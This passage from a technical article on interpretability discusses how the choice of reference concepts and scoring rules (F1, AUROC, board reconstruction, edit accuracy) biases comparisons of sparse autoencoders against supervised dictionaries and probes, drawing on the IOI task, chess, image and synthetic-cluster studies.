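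The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. In the first version of the study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported an edit accuracy above 80% for IO and Pos in every group of heads they edited. Edits to S were less informative, because the model often made the same prediction without the edit. Probes trained separately on the activations confirmed that an edit changed the intended attribute and largely preserved the other two.

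An F1 score would be uninformative for the supervised dictionary, since each vector is active exactly when its own label holds and scores 1 by construction. The researchers instead examined how the vectors interact inside the network. Where an attention head attends depends on dot products between a vector at the current word and vectors at earlier words, which can be broken down into products of supervised vectors. In one of the name movers, most of these products were close to zero, and most of the exceptions were those expected from the known circuit. The other exception was a previously unknown interaction, in which the head reduces its attention to both names and uses position to distinguish them.

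### Testing the choice of attributes

The same tests can reject a list of concepts. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each sentence by its first, second and third names, but the dictionary built from this list approximated the model's behaviour poorly. The list seems just as natural and contains the same information, because the third name shows which of the first two is repeated.

A little algebra suggests why. Let **f**₁, **f**₂ and **f**₃ give the vectors for a name in first, second and third place. Suppose that Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. Moving Mary from second place to first changes the sum of the three vectors by

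$$[\mathbf{f}_1(\text{Mary}) - \mathbf{f}_2(\text{Mary})] - [\mathbf{f}_1(\text{John}) - \mathbf{f}_2(\text{John})]$$

If John is the indirect object instead, moving John from second place to first changes the sum by the negative of this change. A feature for "the indirect object comes first" would have to produce the same change in both cases, and only the zero vector equals its own negative. So a sum of three separate name vectors cannot represent position, which is one of the signals that stop the name movers from attending to John. The labels "black" and "white" failed in Othello for a similar reason.

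So a concept list can fail a test of its own before anyone scores an SAE against it. The tests are less useful for choosing between lists that work. Makelov and colleagues tried a version that combines position with each name, so that Mary has one vector as a first-placed indirect object and another as a second-placed one. Its reconstructions were almost identical to the originals. For most kinds of head and activation, the three-attribute reconstructions explained at least 95% of the variance in the new ones, and the lowest figure was 91%. The new vectors largely imitated the old ones, adding half of the position vector to each name:

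$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{IO = Mary, first}} \approx \mathbf{u}_{\text{IO = Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{Pos = IO first}}$$

The subject's vector supplies the other half. Makelov and colleagues kept the three separate attributes because these match the known circuit and pass the tests, and no other list they tried did better.

### Four ways to represent Mary

Even a good list of reference concepts can give misleading results if the scoring rule requires one latent for each entry. In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues describe several dictionaries that could all represent the same activations. Each would represent Mary, the indirect object, as follows.

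The first is the supervised dictionary, which has one vector for each name.

The second has a vector for each gender and a smaller correction for each name. Mary's supervised vector is the sum of the vector for women's names and Mary's own correction. The correction fires exactly when Mary is the indirect object, so its precision and recall are perfect. But if the gender vector is much longer than the correction, the correction has a low cosine similarity to Mary's supervised vector. A search for the highest cosine similarity would select the gender vector, which is almost as close to the supervised vector for every other woman's name.

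The third dictionary has vectors for overlapping pairs of names. If the names are arranged in a circle, each pair of neighbours has one latent. When Mary is between Anna and Tom, only Mary activates both the "Anna or Mary" latent and the "Mary or Tom" latent. Together the two latents identify Mary, but each also fires for one other name.

The fourth dictionary has a separate vector for every combination of the three attributes, such as "IO is Mary, S is John, IO first". This takes 92,880 latents, of which 430 have Mary as the indirect object. Each of those 430 detects Mary as the indirect object with perfect precision, but fires for only one of the 430 combinations.

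The appendix makes these comparisons in words, and the table adds illustrative numbers. The numbers are based on three assumptions: all names are equally common, the vectors being added are at right angles, and these vectors are equally long, except that the gender vector is three times as long as the correction.

| Dictionary | Latent scored against "IO is Mary" | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | F1 | To change Mary to Mike |
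|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per name | Mary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Swap one latent |
| Gender plus correction | Mary's correction | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Swap two latents |
| Overlapping pairs | Anna or Mary | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Swap two latents |
| One vector per combination | Mary, John, IO first | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Replace the whole description |

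Each of the first three dictionaries can be used to change the name without changing the subject or the position, yet their latents get very different cosine similarity and F1 scores. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs learned something closest to the overlapping groups. Comparing the SAEs directly with the supervised vectors would therefore underrate the SAEs.

### Editing with whatever latents work

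Their solution is to judge a dictionary by the edits it makes possible, without requiring any latent to match a label. They call this *interpretation-agnostic* editing. Let **x**ₛ be the activation for the original sentence and **x**ₜ the activation for the same sentence with one attribute changed. From the latents active in **x**ₛ, the method chooses a set *R* to remove, and from those active in **x**ₜ, a set *A* to add. It may choose at most *k* latents in total, and it tries to make the result as close as possible to **x**ₜ:

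$$\min_{R,\,A} \Bigl\lVert \mathbf{x}_s - \sum_{i \in R} f_i(\mathbf{x}_s)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{x}_t \Bigr\rVert$$

Finding the best choice is computationally hard in general, so the researchers used a greedy algorithm. It chooses separately for each sentence, which means an SAE isn't penalized for representing Mary by different latents in different contexts.

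*Interpretation-aware* editing uses the labels to choose latents. To change Mary to Mike, it removes the active latents with the highest F1 scores for "IO is Mary" and adds the latents with the highest scores for "IO is Mike". This is closer to how someone would use an SAE in practice, when the activation for the desired sentence may not be available.

Edit accuracy alone would reward the dictionary with one vector for every combination, since swapping a single latent would produce exactly the right activation. But that swap replaces the subject and the position as well as the indirect object. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measure the contribution of each latent to the reconstruction:

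$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b})}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b} \rVert^2}$$

The weights in a reconstruction add up to 1. If a reconstruction consists of a name vector of length 2 and two other vectors of length 1, all at right angles, removing the name vector removes 4/6, or 0.67, of the weight. Removing a latent that represents the whole combination removes all of it. A good edit has high accuracy and removes about as much weight as the supervised edit.

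### How SAEs compare with the standard

The researchers trained some SAEs only on activations from the indirect-object sentences and others on activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. "Vanilla" SAEs, trained with the standard sparsity penalty, did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on the indirect-object sentences, but were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Allowing edits to change more latents helped only slightly.

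Vanilla SAEs trained on web text did worse on all three tests. Edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes even that failed. Makelov and colleagues found that these SAEs were about as good for editing as task-trained SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed fixed at their random starting values.

The published version added gated and TopK SAEs. In the main comparison, each SAE edit was limited to removing one latent and adding one, as in a supervised edit. The gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary and the TopK SAEs came closer still, especially when the method could use any latents that worked. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) reports the same ranking from a more systematic comparison. The title says that SAEs "match" the supervised features, but the abstract says only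 that TopK SAEs "almost match" them in edit quality.

The design of these SAEs may partly explain the ranking. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can lower the usual sparsity penalty by making its latents weaker, even if the same latents fire. A latent that is too weak removes too little of the old name and adds too little of the new one. Gated SAEs address this by calculating a latent's strength separately from whether it fires, but unlike TopK SAEs, they still control the number of active latents indirectly, through a penalty.

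The success of the TopK SAEs also depended on what the researchers already knew. They allowed three active latents because the supervised dictionary uses three vectors at a time. They trained the SAEs on sentences that differ almost only in the names, their order and a few objects and places. They selected SAEs partly for their performance at editing. These results show that an SAE can learn a useful description of the task under favourable conditions, but not that an SAE trained on general text would find one.

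Two smaller experiments extend the method. In the first, GPT-2 Small reads sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" and should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. In 90% of cases, swapping as few as two latents of a vanilla SAE gave the same prediction as inserting the true activations. Without an edit, the predictions matched in 38% of cases. This SAE had been trained on the task itself.

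The second experiment used a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with "So Lily really loved both". The researchers edited the animal and checked whether the new one became more probable than the five alternatives. It did 77% of the time when they inserted the true activation, and 73% of the time with a supervised edit. TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training data could not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit, even with eight latents changed. The model and task were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it adds to the doubt about whether the main result depends on task-specific training.

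### Scoring latents against combinations of labels

Besides single attribute values, Makelov and colleagues computed F1 scores for combinations such as "IO is Mary and comes first", groups of up to 10 names (up to 30 for SAEs trained on web text), and the gender usually associated with a name. Many latents had an F1 above 0.8 for one of these descriptions. One responded to 23 names, including Elijah, Eric, Ethan, Emily and Eleanor, with an F1 of 0.86, but would have scored very poorly against any single name.

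Another latent fired when the indirect object began with the letter E. On ordinary web text, it fired immediately before words beginning with E and made those words more probable. The supervised dictionary has no attribute for spelling, so only the more flexible scoring and manual inspection revealed this latent.

But flexibility makes a high score easier to obtain. A latent that fired for ten unrelated names would score perfectly for the group made up of those ten. The researchers acknowledge that the best description of any latent is the list of inputs on which it fires, and that a useful description must also be simple, which is harder to define. Their experiments with removing latents provide some evidence that the descriptions are more than coincidences. The model often retained much of its performance on the task when they kept only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6, and often lost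 much of it when they removed those latents.

### What the standard reveals about missed concepts

A supervised dictionary can help decide whether a missed concept counts against the SAE. In one name mover head, the vector that determines where the head attends contains information about both the indirect object and the subject. Removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the model uses both. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on this vector with many settings. With the best settings, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for about 85% of names when the name was the indirect object, but for only about 10% when it was the subject.

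The supervised vectors for the subject are slightly shorter than those for the indirect object, and the researchers suspected that this was why the SAEs missed subject names. To test this, they subtracted part of each indirect-object vector from the activations before training the SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subject names the SAEs found. They call this effect *feature occlusion*. They reproduced it with artificial activations made from random vectors of two different lengths, although it disappeared when they accepted latents with lower F1 scores. The information about subject names was present in linear form and the model used it, so the misses are more plausibly a fault of the SAEs than of the concept list.

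Position has only two values, but SAEs trained on the same vector often split it among ten or more latents, each firing on a small group of sentences with no obvious shared meaning. Overfitting to one dataset does not fully explain this, because SAEs trained on different data produced latents that were more similar than chance would predict.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the training objective itself favours this splitting, using points generated from two overlapping clouds in 100 dimensions. They could construct an SAE with 1,000 largely random latents that had a lower training loss than the obvious dictionary, which has one latent for each cloud. This held for every strength of the sparsity penalty they tried. Their estimates of the loss did not depend on a particular training set, so more data would not change this result. They caution that splitting an attribute isn't necessarily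 a failure, since a two-valued attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the network's activations.

### The attributes are still the researchers' choice

Identifying suitable attributes takes considerable work, and the tasks so far use rigid sentence templates. The most important limitation for the comparison is that interpretation-agnostic editing still depends on the researchers' list of attributes. The SAE can use any latents to make an edit, but the researchers choose the edits, creating the target activation by changing IO, S or Pos. An SAE therefore gets credit only for separating those attributes. Only the sufficiency and necessity tests do not depend on the list, and they evaluate the reconstruction as a whole, not how the dictionary divides it.

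Makelov and colleagues compare the risk to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". Several lists could fit the network's computations equally well but differ fundamentally. The researchers defend their choice partly on practical grounds. A person who wants to control the model will want to change the name it predicts, so edit accuracy is a reasonable measure of usefulness for this purpose. But if the network built names from their spelling, an SAE that found a separate feature for each letter might need to change several latents to turn "Mary" into "Mike". With a limit of two changes, it could score badly even though it described the network correctly.

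## How the choice of concepts can favour one method over another

The mismatch between names and letters is one case of a problem that can affect any comparison scoring latents against a list of concepts. An invented example shows how large the effect can be, and that the scoring rule matters as much as the list.

### Four objects and two dictionaries

Suppose that a network receives four objects equally often: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Dictionary A has four latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. Dictionary B also has four, one for each object. Both identify every object perfectly, so they contain the same information.

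Take the list {red, blue, square, circle}. Dictionary A has a perfect latent for every concept, so its coverage is 1. In dictionary B, the best latents for "red" are "red square" and "red circle". The first of these fires only on red objects, so its precision is 1, but it misses the red circle, so its recall is 1/2:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.67$$

The other three concepts give the same result, and B's coverage is 0.67.

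If the reference list is instead the four combinations, dictionary B scores 1. For "red square", A's best latents are "red" and "square". The "red" latent always fires on a red square, so its recall is 1, but half of its firings are on the red circle, so its precision is 1/2. Its F1 is again 0.67, and so is A's coverage.

Board reconstruction gives a latent a label only if the latent's precision for that label is at least 0.95. A and B both score 1 on the list of colours and shapes. B's "red square" latent, for example, receives the labels "red" and "square", which are exactly the concepts true of a red square. B also scores 1 on the combinations, but A scores 0 because none of its latents has a precision above 0.5 for any combination. None of them receives a label, so the prediction is always empty.

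AUROC, the measure Huben used for Othello, gives a third pattern. When B's "red square" latent is used to detect "red", it fires on half of the positives and none of the negatives, so its AUROC is 0.75. When A's "red" latent is used to detect "red square", it fires on all the positives and a third of the negatives, so its AUROC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.83.

| Score | Dictionary | Colours and shapes | Combinations | All eight concepts |
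|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Coverage | B | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Board reconstruction | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Board reconstruction | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average best AUROC | A | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Average best AUROC | B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With coverage, the choice of concepts determines which method scores higher, and a list with equal numbers of each kind of concept produces a tie. On that balanced list, the other two scores favour different methods. Board reconstruction favours narrow latents because it can combine latents with "or" but not with "and". It can recover "red" from "red square or red circle", but it can't recover "red square" from A's broad latents because that would require "red and square". AUROC favours broad latents because a few false alarms among many negatives barely lower the score.

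None of these numbers depends on how the network represents the objects. If the network stores colour and shape separately, A is the correct description, but B still scores at least as high as A on board reconstruction.

### Broad and narrow concepts

Real SAEs differ in granularity in much the same way. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about 1 million latents, has a latent for San Francisco. In its place, the SAE with 4 million latents has two, and the SAE with 34 million has eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. If a concept divides evenly among *n* latents that never fire together, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/*n*, so

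$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n + 1}$$

If a concept is split evenly among latents that fire only on it, each latent has an F1 of 0.67 when there are two latents and 0.17 when there are eleven. Real latents overlap and vary in frequency, so these figures are only a guide, but the largest SAE would probably look the worst on the concept "San Francisco". Testing on the eleven narrower concepts instead would reverse the result, because the single broad latent would have a recall of 1 but a precision of about 1/11 for each of them, giving an F1 of 0.17 again.

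A list that mixes general and specific concepts is fairer, but it has another problem. A general latent may not fire when a more specific one does, which is known as *absorption*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of latents for "tennis" and "tennis racket". Every image that activates the "tennis racket" latent should also activate the "tennis" latent. If none of them do, and 40% of tennis images contain a racket, the "tennis" latent has a recall of at most 0.6 and an F1 of at most 0.75. In a soft form of absorption, the general latent still fires but becomes weaker as the specific one becomes stronger. Scores that count a latent as firing only above some fraction of its maximum strength could record these weaker activations as misses.

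Grandien and colleagues tested SAEs trained on visual data, including some designed to produce hierarchies, and found that both forms of absorption systematically damaged the relation between general and specific latents. These SAEs would score poorly if the reference list contained general concepts, but the fault would not show if it contained only specific ones, because a latent for a specific concept such as "tennis racket" may still match it perfectly.

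One way to avoid the problem is to measure the relation directly. Grandien and colleagues compute how often a general latent is active when the specific latent paired with it is active. This requires no labels, but someone still has to decide which latents form a pair, either through the design of the SAE or by analysing it afterwards.

### Rare concepts

A concept's frequency also affects which dictionaries have a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues measured this with 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose single-word names with few other common meanings. For each concept, they ran the model on a phrase that named it and took the five most active latents at the end of the phrase. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

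Common concepts almost always had a latent, while very rare ones did not. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents in use. Many latents never fire after training, so N is smaller than the total number of latents.

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents in use | Frequency at which a latent becomes likely |
|---|---|---|
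| 1.0 million | about 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

A list of concepts that each appear once in 5 million tokens would therefore make the largest SAE look far better than the smallest. A list of concepts that each appear once in 10,000 tokens would give it no such advantage, and might favour the smallest, because the largest is more likely to have split each concept into several features. Both lists would be reasonable, since a researcher interested in everyday topics would choose the common concepts, and one looking for signs of an unusual danger might choose the rare ones.

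Concept frequency also affects comparisons between SAEs and linear probes. A researcher can usually collect enough examples of even a rare concept to train a probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives, but the concept seldom appears in the text used to train an SAE. Rare concepts therefore widen the gap between the two methods, even if the network represents them as clearly as common ones.

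A model may represent rare concepts less clearly than common ones. If a concept appeared too rarely in the model's training text for the model to form a feature for it, the missing latent would not be a failure of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in that text or in the SAEs' training text mattered, because the two were very similar. There is at least some evidence that the model has the information about London's boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of them when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% in the largest SAE. Even then, a missing latent does not mean the information is missing because, as they point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

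### More latents, more chances

In the chess study, the wider dictionaries may have gained some of their coverage simply because they had more candidate features for each concept. The size of this effect depends on the amount of test data.

For AUROC, it is easy to estimate. If a latent has nothing to do with a concept, its score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

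where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of test inputs with and without the concept. With 100 of each, σ is about 0.041. The best of 1,024 independent, unrelated latents would then score about 0.63 by luck, and the best of 16,384 about 0.66. With 5,000 of each, both figures fall to about 0.52. Real latents are neither independent nor free of ties, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that luck of this kind matters mainly for rare concepts and small test sets. Choosing the best latent on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half removes most of the problem.

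More data does not rule out latents that are related to a concept but don't represent it. For example, a latent for chess endgames would partly detect the absence of queens, in new games as well as old ones. A larger dictionary is likely to contain more of these partial matches, and a few of them will be close enough to raise the maximum score. Another sample of games would reproduce this improvement, but the improvement doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a latent for the concept.

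### Choosing an SAE with one list and using it on another

Researchers also use concept lists to choose an SAE, which can carry a list's bias into later results. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) took a precaution against this in its study of Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves people of a given rating would make, including their mistakes. The study asked whether the network lacks knowledge when it imitates a weak player, or has the knowledge and doesn't use it.

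They needed an SAE to test this, and thought that reconstruction error alone would not show whether a dictionary captured the structure of chess. So they trained SAEs of several widths and levels of sparsity and scored each against 93 labelled concepts. Of these, 64 concern where pieces are, and 29 are other facts about the position, such as checks, open files (columns without pawns) and possible captures on important squares. For each concept they took the AUROC of the best single latent, then kept the SAE with the highest total. It was the widest they had tried, with 16,384 latents for 1,024 dimensions. It may well be the best dictionary, but it also had the most latents from which to pick the best score for each concept.

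The researchers kept these 93 concepts separate from the 172 used in their main experiments. Most of the 172 concern threats, such as whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and the rest include forks, pins and king safety. Linear probes detected the 172 concepts with about 96% accuracy on average, and accuracy barely changed with the rating the network was imitating. The network therefore seems to encode these concepts even when it plays badly.

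Jiao and colleagues tested whether the knowledge could change Maia-2's moves by strengthening the latents most closely associated with each concept. They used positions where the model blunders when imitating a weak player but finds the best move when imitating a strong one. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random latents. Retraining only the network's final layer raised it to 82.8%.

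Separating the lists prevents one kind of circularity, in which an SAE is selected for its scores on the same concepts it later has to change. The separation is incomplete, because both lists include open files and captures on important squares. A piece must also be on a square before anything can threaten it there, so latents for piece locations already help to identify many of the threats. An SAE that divided the board in some other way would have been at a disadvantage on both lists. Only the selected SAE went through the steering experiment, so it remains unclear whether selecting by the 93 concepts gave a better SAE for steering than selecting by reconstruction error would have.

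### The shape of a concept

The way a concept's examples are arranged in the space of activations can also favour one method over another. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE can isolate only certain arrangements.

Their argument starts with the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes the strengths of the latents. Multiplying the activation **x** by the encoder's matrix and adding the constants gives a vector **v** with one entry for each latent. For the common types of SAE, the nonlinear step that follows amounts to finding the nearest point to **v** in some permitted set *S*, or to a simple combination of such steps:

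$$g(\mathbf{v}) = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\pi} \in S} \lVert \boldsymbol{\pi} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2$$

For the standard SAE, *S* contains every vector without negative entries, so the nearest point is **v** with its negative entries set to zero. For a TopK SAE, *S* contains the vectors with no negative entries and at most *k* positive ones, so the nearest point is **v** with all but its *k* largest positive entries set to zero.

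The permitted set determines a latent's *receptive field*, the region of activation space in which it fires. In a standard SAE, latent *i* fires when

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i > 0$$

where **w**ᵢ is its row of the matrix and *b*ᵢ is its constant. The boundary of this region is flat, so the latent fires everywhere on one side of it. A JumpReLU latent has the same kind of region. Raising the threshold at which a latent counts as firing moves the boundary but doesn't bend it, so trying several thresholds, as coverage does, cannot remove the restriction.

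In a TopK SAE, a latent fires when its product **w**ᵢ·**x** is among the *k* largest across all latents. Multiplying **x** by a positive number leaves the order of these products unchanged, so whether a latent fires depends only on the direction of **x**. Its receptive field, the set of activations on which it fires, is therefore a set of wedges that meet at one point. A latent detects a concept perfectly only if its receptive field contains every activation with the concept and no others, which gives the conditions in the table.

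| Type of SAE | Where a latent fires | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all the others |
| TopK | In wedges that meet at a point | Those that differ from the others in direction and vary in about the same number of dimensions |

A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents for each input. Describing the variation within a concept takes about as many latents as the concept has dimensions, so a TopK SAE has too few for complex concepts or more than it needs for simple ones.

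### Testing the conditions

To test the claim about boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues generated six clusters of points on a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternating between distances of 1 and 3 from it. A straight line can easily separate an outer cluster from the rest. An inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any line that has it on one side also has at least one outer cluster on that side.

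Latents in the standard and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if it fires on the right cluster and two others of the same size. A line could separate the inner cluster and just one other from the rest, which would give an F1 of about 0.67, so the shape of the receptive field explains most of the shortfall but not all of it. TopK latents had moderate scores on both clusters. These differences did not show up in reconstruction error, which was similar for all the SAEs except TopK with many active latents. That SAE reconstructed the data better because it had learned to use two latents as a pair of axes for the whole plane.

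The test of dimensions used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with points that varied along 6 dimensions in the simplest cluster and 126 in the most complex. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other types could activate more latents for the more complex clusters, and they explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

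The researchers also designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both restrictions. Each of its latents has a reference point in activation space, and the latent's strength depends on how close the activation is to that point compared with those of other latents. Receptive fields are therefore small regions that can take many shapes, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters.

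SpaDE also did well on trained networks. Its best latents for parts of speech had an F1 of 1 in a small language model trained on the artificial English grammar of Menon and colleagues, while standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the best latents for all ten image classes. Tuning did not favour SpaDE in the grammar comparison, because the researchers kept its settings from the synthetic experiments but chose the best results of the other methods from a range of settings.

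However, the choice of concepts did favour SpaDE. In every one of these tests, the presence of one concept rules out the others, since a point belongs to one cluster, a word has one part of speech, and a picture has one class. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation. Latents that respond to a small region are ideal for such concepts, but it is less clear that they suit concepts that combine freely. Red objects of many different shapes would be spread over many regions, and SpaDE might well give each region its own latent, like dictionary B in the example above. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE can produce latents for overly specific cases. The ranking could be quite different on data made by adding directions together, such as SynthSAEBench. The experiments therefore support the claim that different SAEs find different concepts more strongly than the claim that SpaDE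 is better at finding features.

Later theoretical work supports the broader claim. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) analysed SAEs that have no constant term and use the same unit-length vectors to detect latents and to rebuild the activation. It found that training pushes the vectors of latents that fire together towards right angles. Adding constants or separate detection vectors relaxes this pressure, and SAEs trained on Pythia-160M behaved as predicted. If a network's own features overlap and often occur together, the more constrained design will tend to get their directions wrong, so a reference list with many such pairs would count against that design.

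### One network, two sets of labels

These experiments varied the type of SAE and kept the concepts the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead kept one image network and changed the labelled pictures used to interpret it. Their study is the clearest measurement of how much the labels alone can matter. The network classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The labels came from two public collections, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), in which people had marked objects and their parts.

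The researchers applied three methods to the network, each with both collections. *NetDissect* labels a neuron with the concept whose marked regions best overlap the parts of images where the neuron is highly active. Of 123 neurons that were highly active for some concept in both collections, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix, which lists the labels. NetDissect labelled one neuron as a pool table detector with ADE20k and as a horse detector with Pascal.

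The scores changed along with the labels. That neuron's overlap was 0.069 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses. Another scored 0.042 for tents and 0.279 for buses. A researcher comparing two methods by how well their units match concepts could therefore get quite different scores for the same unit, depending on which collection they used. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold for both of their labels, so neurons that respond to several things are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

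The second method, *TCAV*, trains a linear probe for each concept and treats its weight vector as the concept's direction. The researchers compared the vectors from the two collections for 32 concepts that appear often enough in both. The probes worked well, averaging an AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept averaged only 0.078 (a table in the paper gives 0.087). It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". The activations have 512 dimensions, in which two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so the two vectors for a concept were barely more alike than random ones.

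The two probes could still detect the same thing despite the low similarity between their weights. A probe's weights depend partly on what it has to ignore, and when a concept is easy to read, many different weight vectors can separate the examples almost equally well. Applying each probe to the other collection's images would test this more directly. The low similarity is still a serious problem for any score that compares a latent's direction with a probe's, because a latent that closely matched one probe's vector could not also match the other's.

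The third method, a simple baseline, predicts the network's output from the concepts that people marked in the image. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard, while with Pascal they were a plaything and a road.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pictures that count as bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. The vocabulary must matter too, since a method can assign only labels that the collection contains. To check roughly how well each collection suits the network, the researchers retrained its final layer to reproduce its own predictions on the new images. The retrained layer's predictions matched the original ones 75.7% of the time on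 ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but few large labelled collections exist.

### Concepts that are harder than the task

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the network could plausibly be using the listed concepts to make its decisions. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, those objects should be at least as easy to learn as bathrooms. The researchers compared them using normalised average precision, a measure of detection accuracy that adjusts for how common each concept is, with 100% being a perfect score.

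The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection that includes both ADE20k and Pascal, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts describing the birds and 65.9% for the species. The network scored 43.3% for bathrooms. An established method explained this class using toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%), countertops (12.6%), bathtubs (11.1%) and screen doors (9.6%), all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom.

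The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the networks were trained on them. The concepts were detected only with a linear probe on the activations of a network trained for another purpose. Using activations from a scene network made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either. A concept might also be hard to detect because the labels are incomplete or the object is small. Still, a concept that a probe can barely detect is a poor test of an SAE, as forks and pins were in chess.

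The study also did not involve SAEs, and it tested each method on only one network. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with other networks or collections. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) cites the result and describes its own experiments as complementary. They show a related effect with artificial images, where a vector for "stripes" learned from pictures with the stripes on the left responds differently from one learned with the stripes on the right. Both studies indicate that the concept being tested depends partly on the examples chosen to represent it, but the size of this effect for language models and SAEs is still unknown.

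### Concepts that nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection to judging SAEs by lists of known concepts. They divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. It is an input when someone has already named it, as in deciding whether a text mentions dogs or making a model's answers less flattering. Other tasks produce concepts that nobody had specified, such as those that predict the popularity of news headlines or those a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

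"Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts" argues that the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from tasks that use known concepts, and the encouraging ones from tasks that look for unknown concepts. In one large evaluation, classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations across 113 labelled tasks. In another, with 500 concepts, several simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about them.

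The way the methods work gives a reason to expect the first result. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and in practice they contain less. A supervised method also trains on labels for the concept being tested. A list of known concepts therefore tests SAEs on the work that supervised methods do best and leaves out the work researchers most need SAEs for.

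A claim to have discovered something still has to be checked against a standard. Peng and colleagues describe the usual check, in which a language model proposes a concept for a latent and researchers measure how well that concept predicts the latent's activity. This is also a comparison with labels, but the language model supplies them after the latents are found, so researchers don't have to think of the concepts in advance. The labels are still limited to what the language model can put into words, so a latent that fits no short description will score badly even if it matches a feature exactly.

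Some tasks allow a concept to be tested without a list of known features. If a latent suggests that headlines about surprise attract more clicks, researchers can check the claim on new headlines. A concept that passes this test is useful for studying headlines, but passing doesn't show that the network uses the concept, since a latent can predict clicks by combining several features or by tracking something that merely accompanies them.

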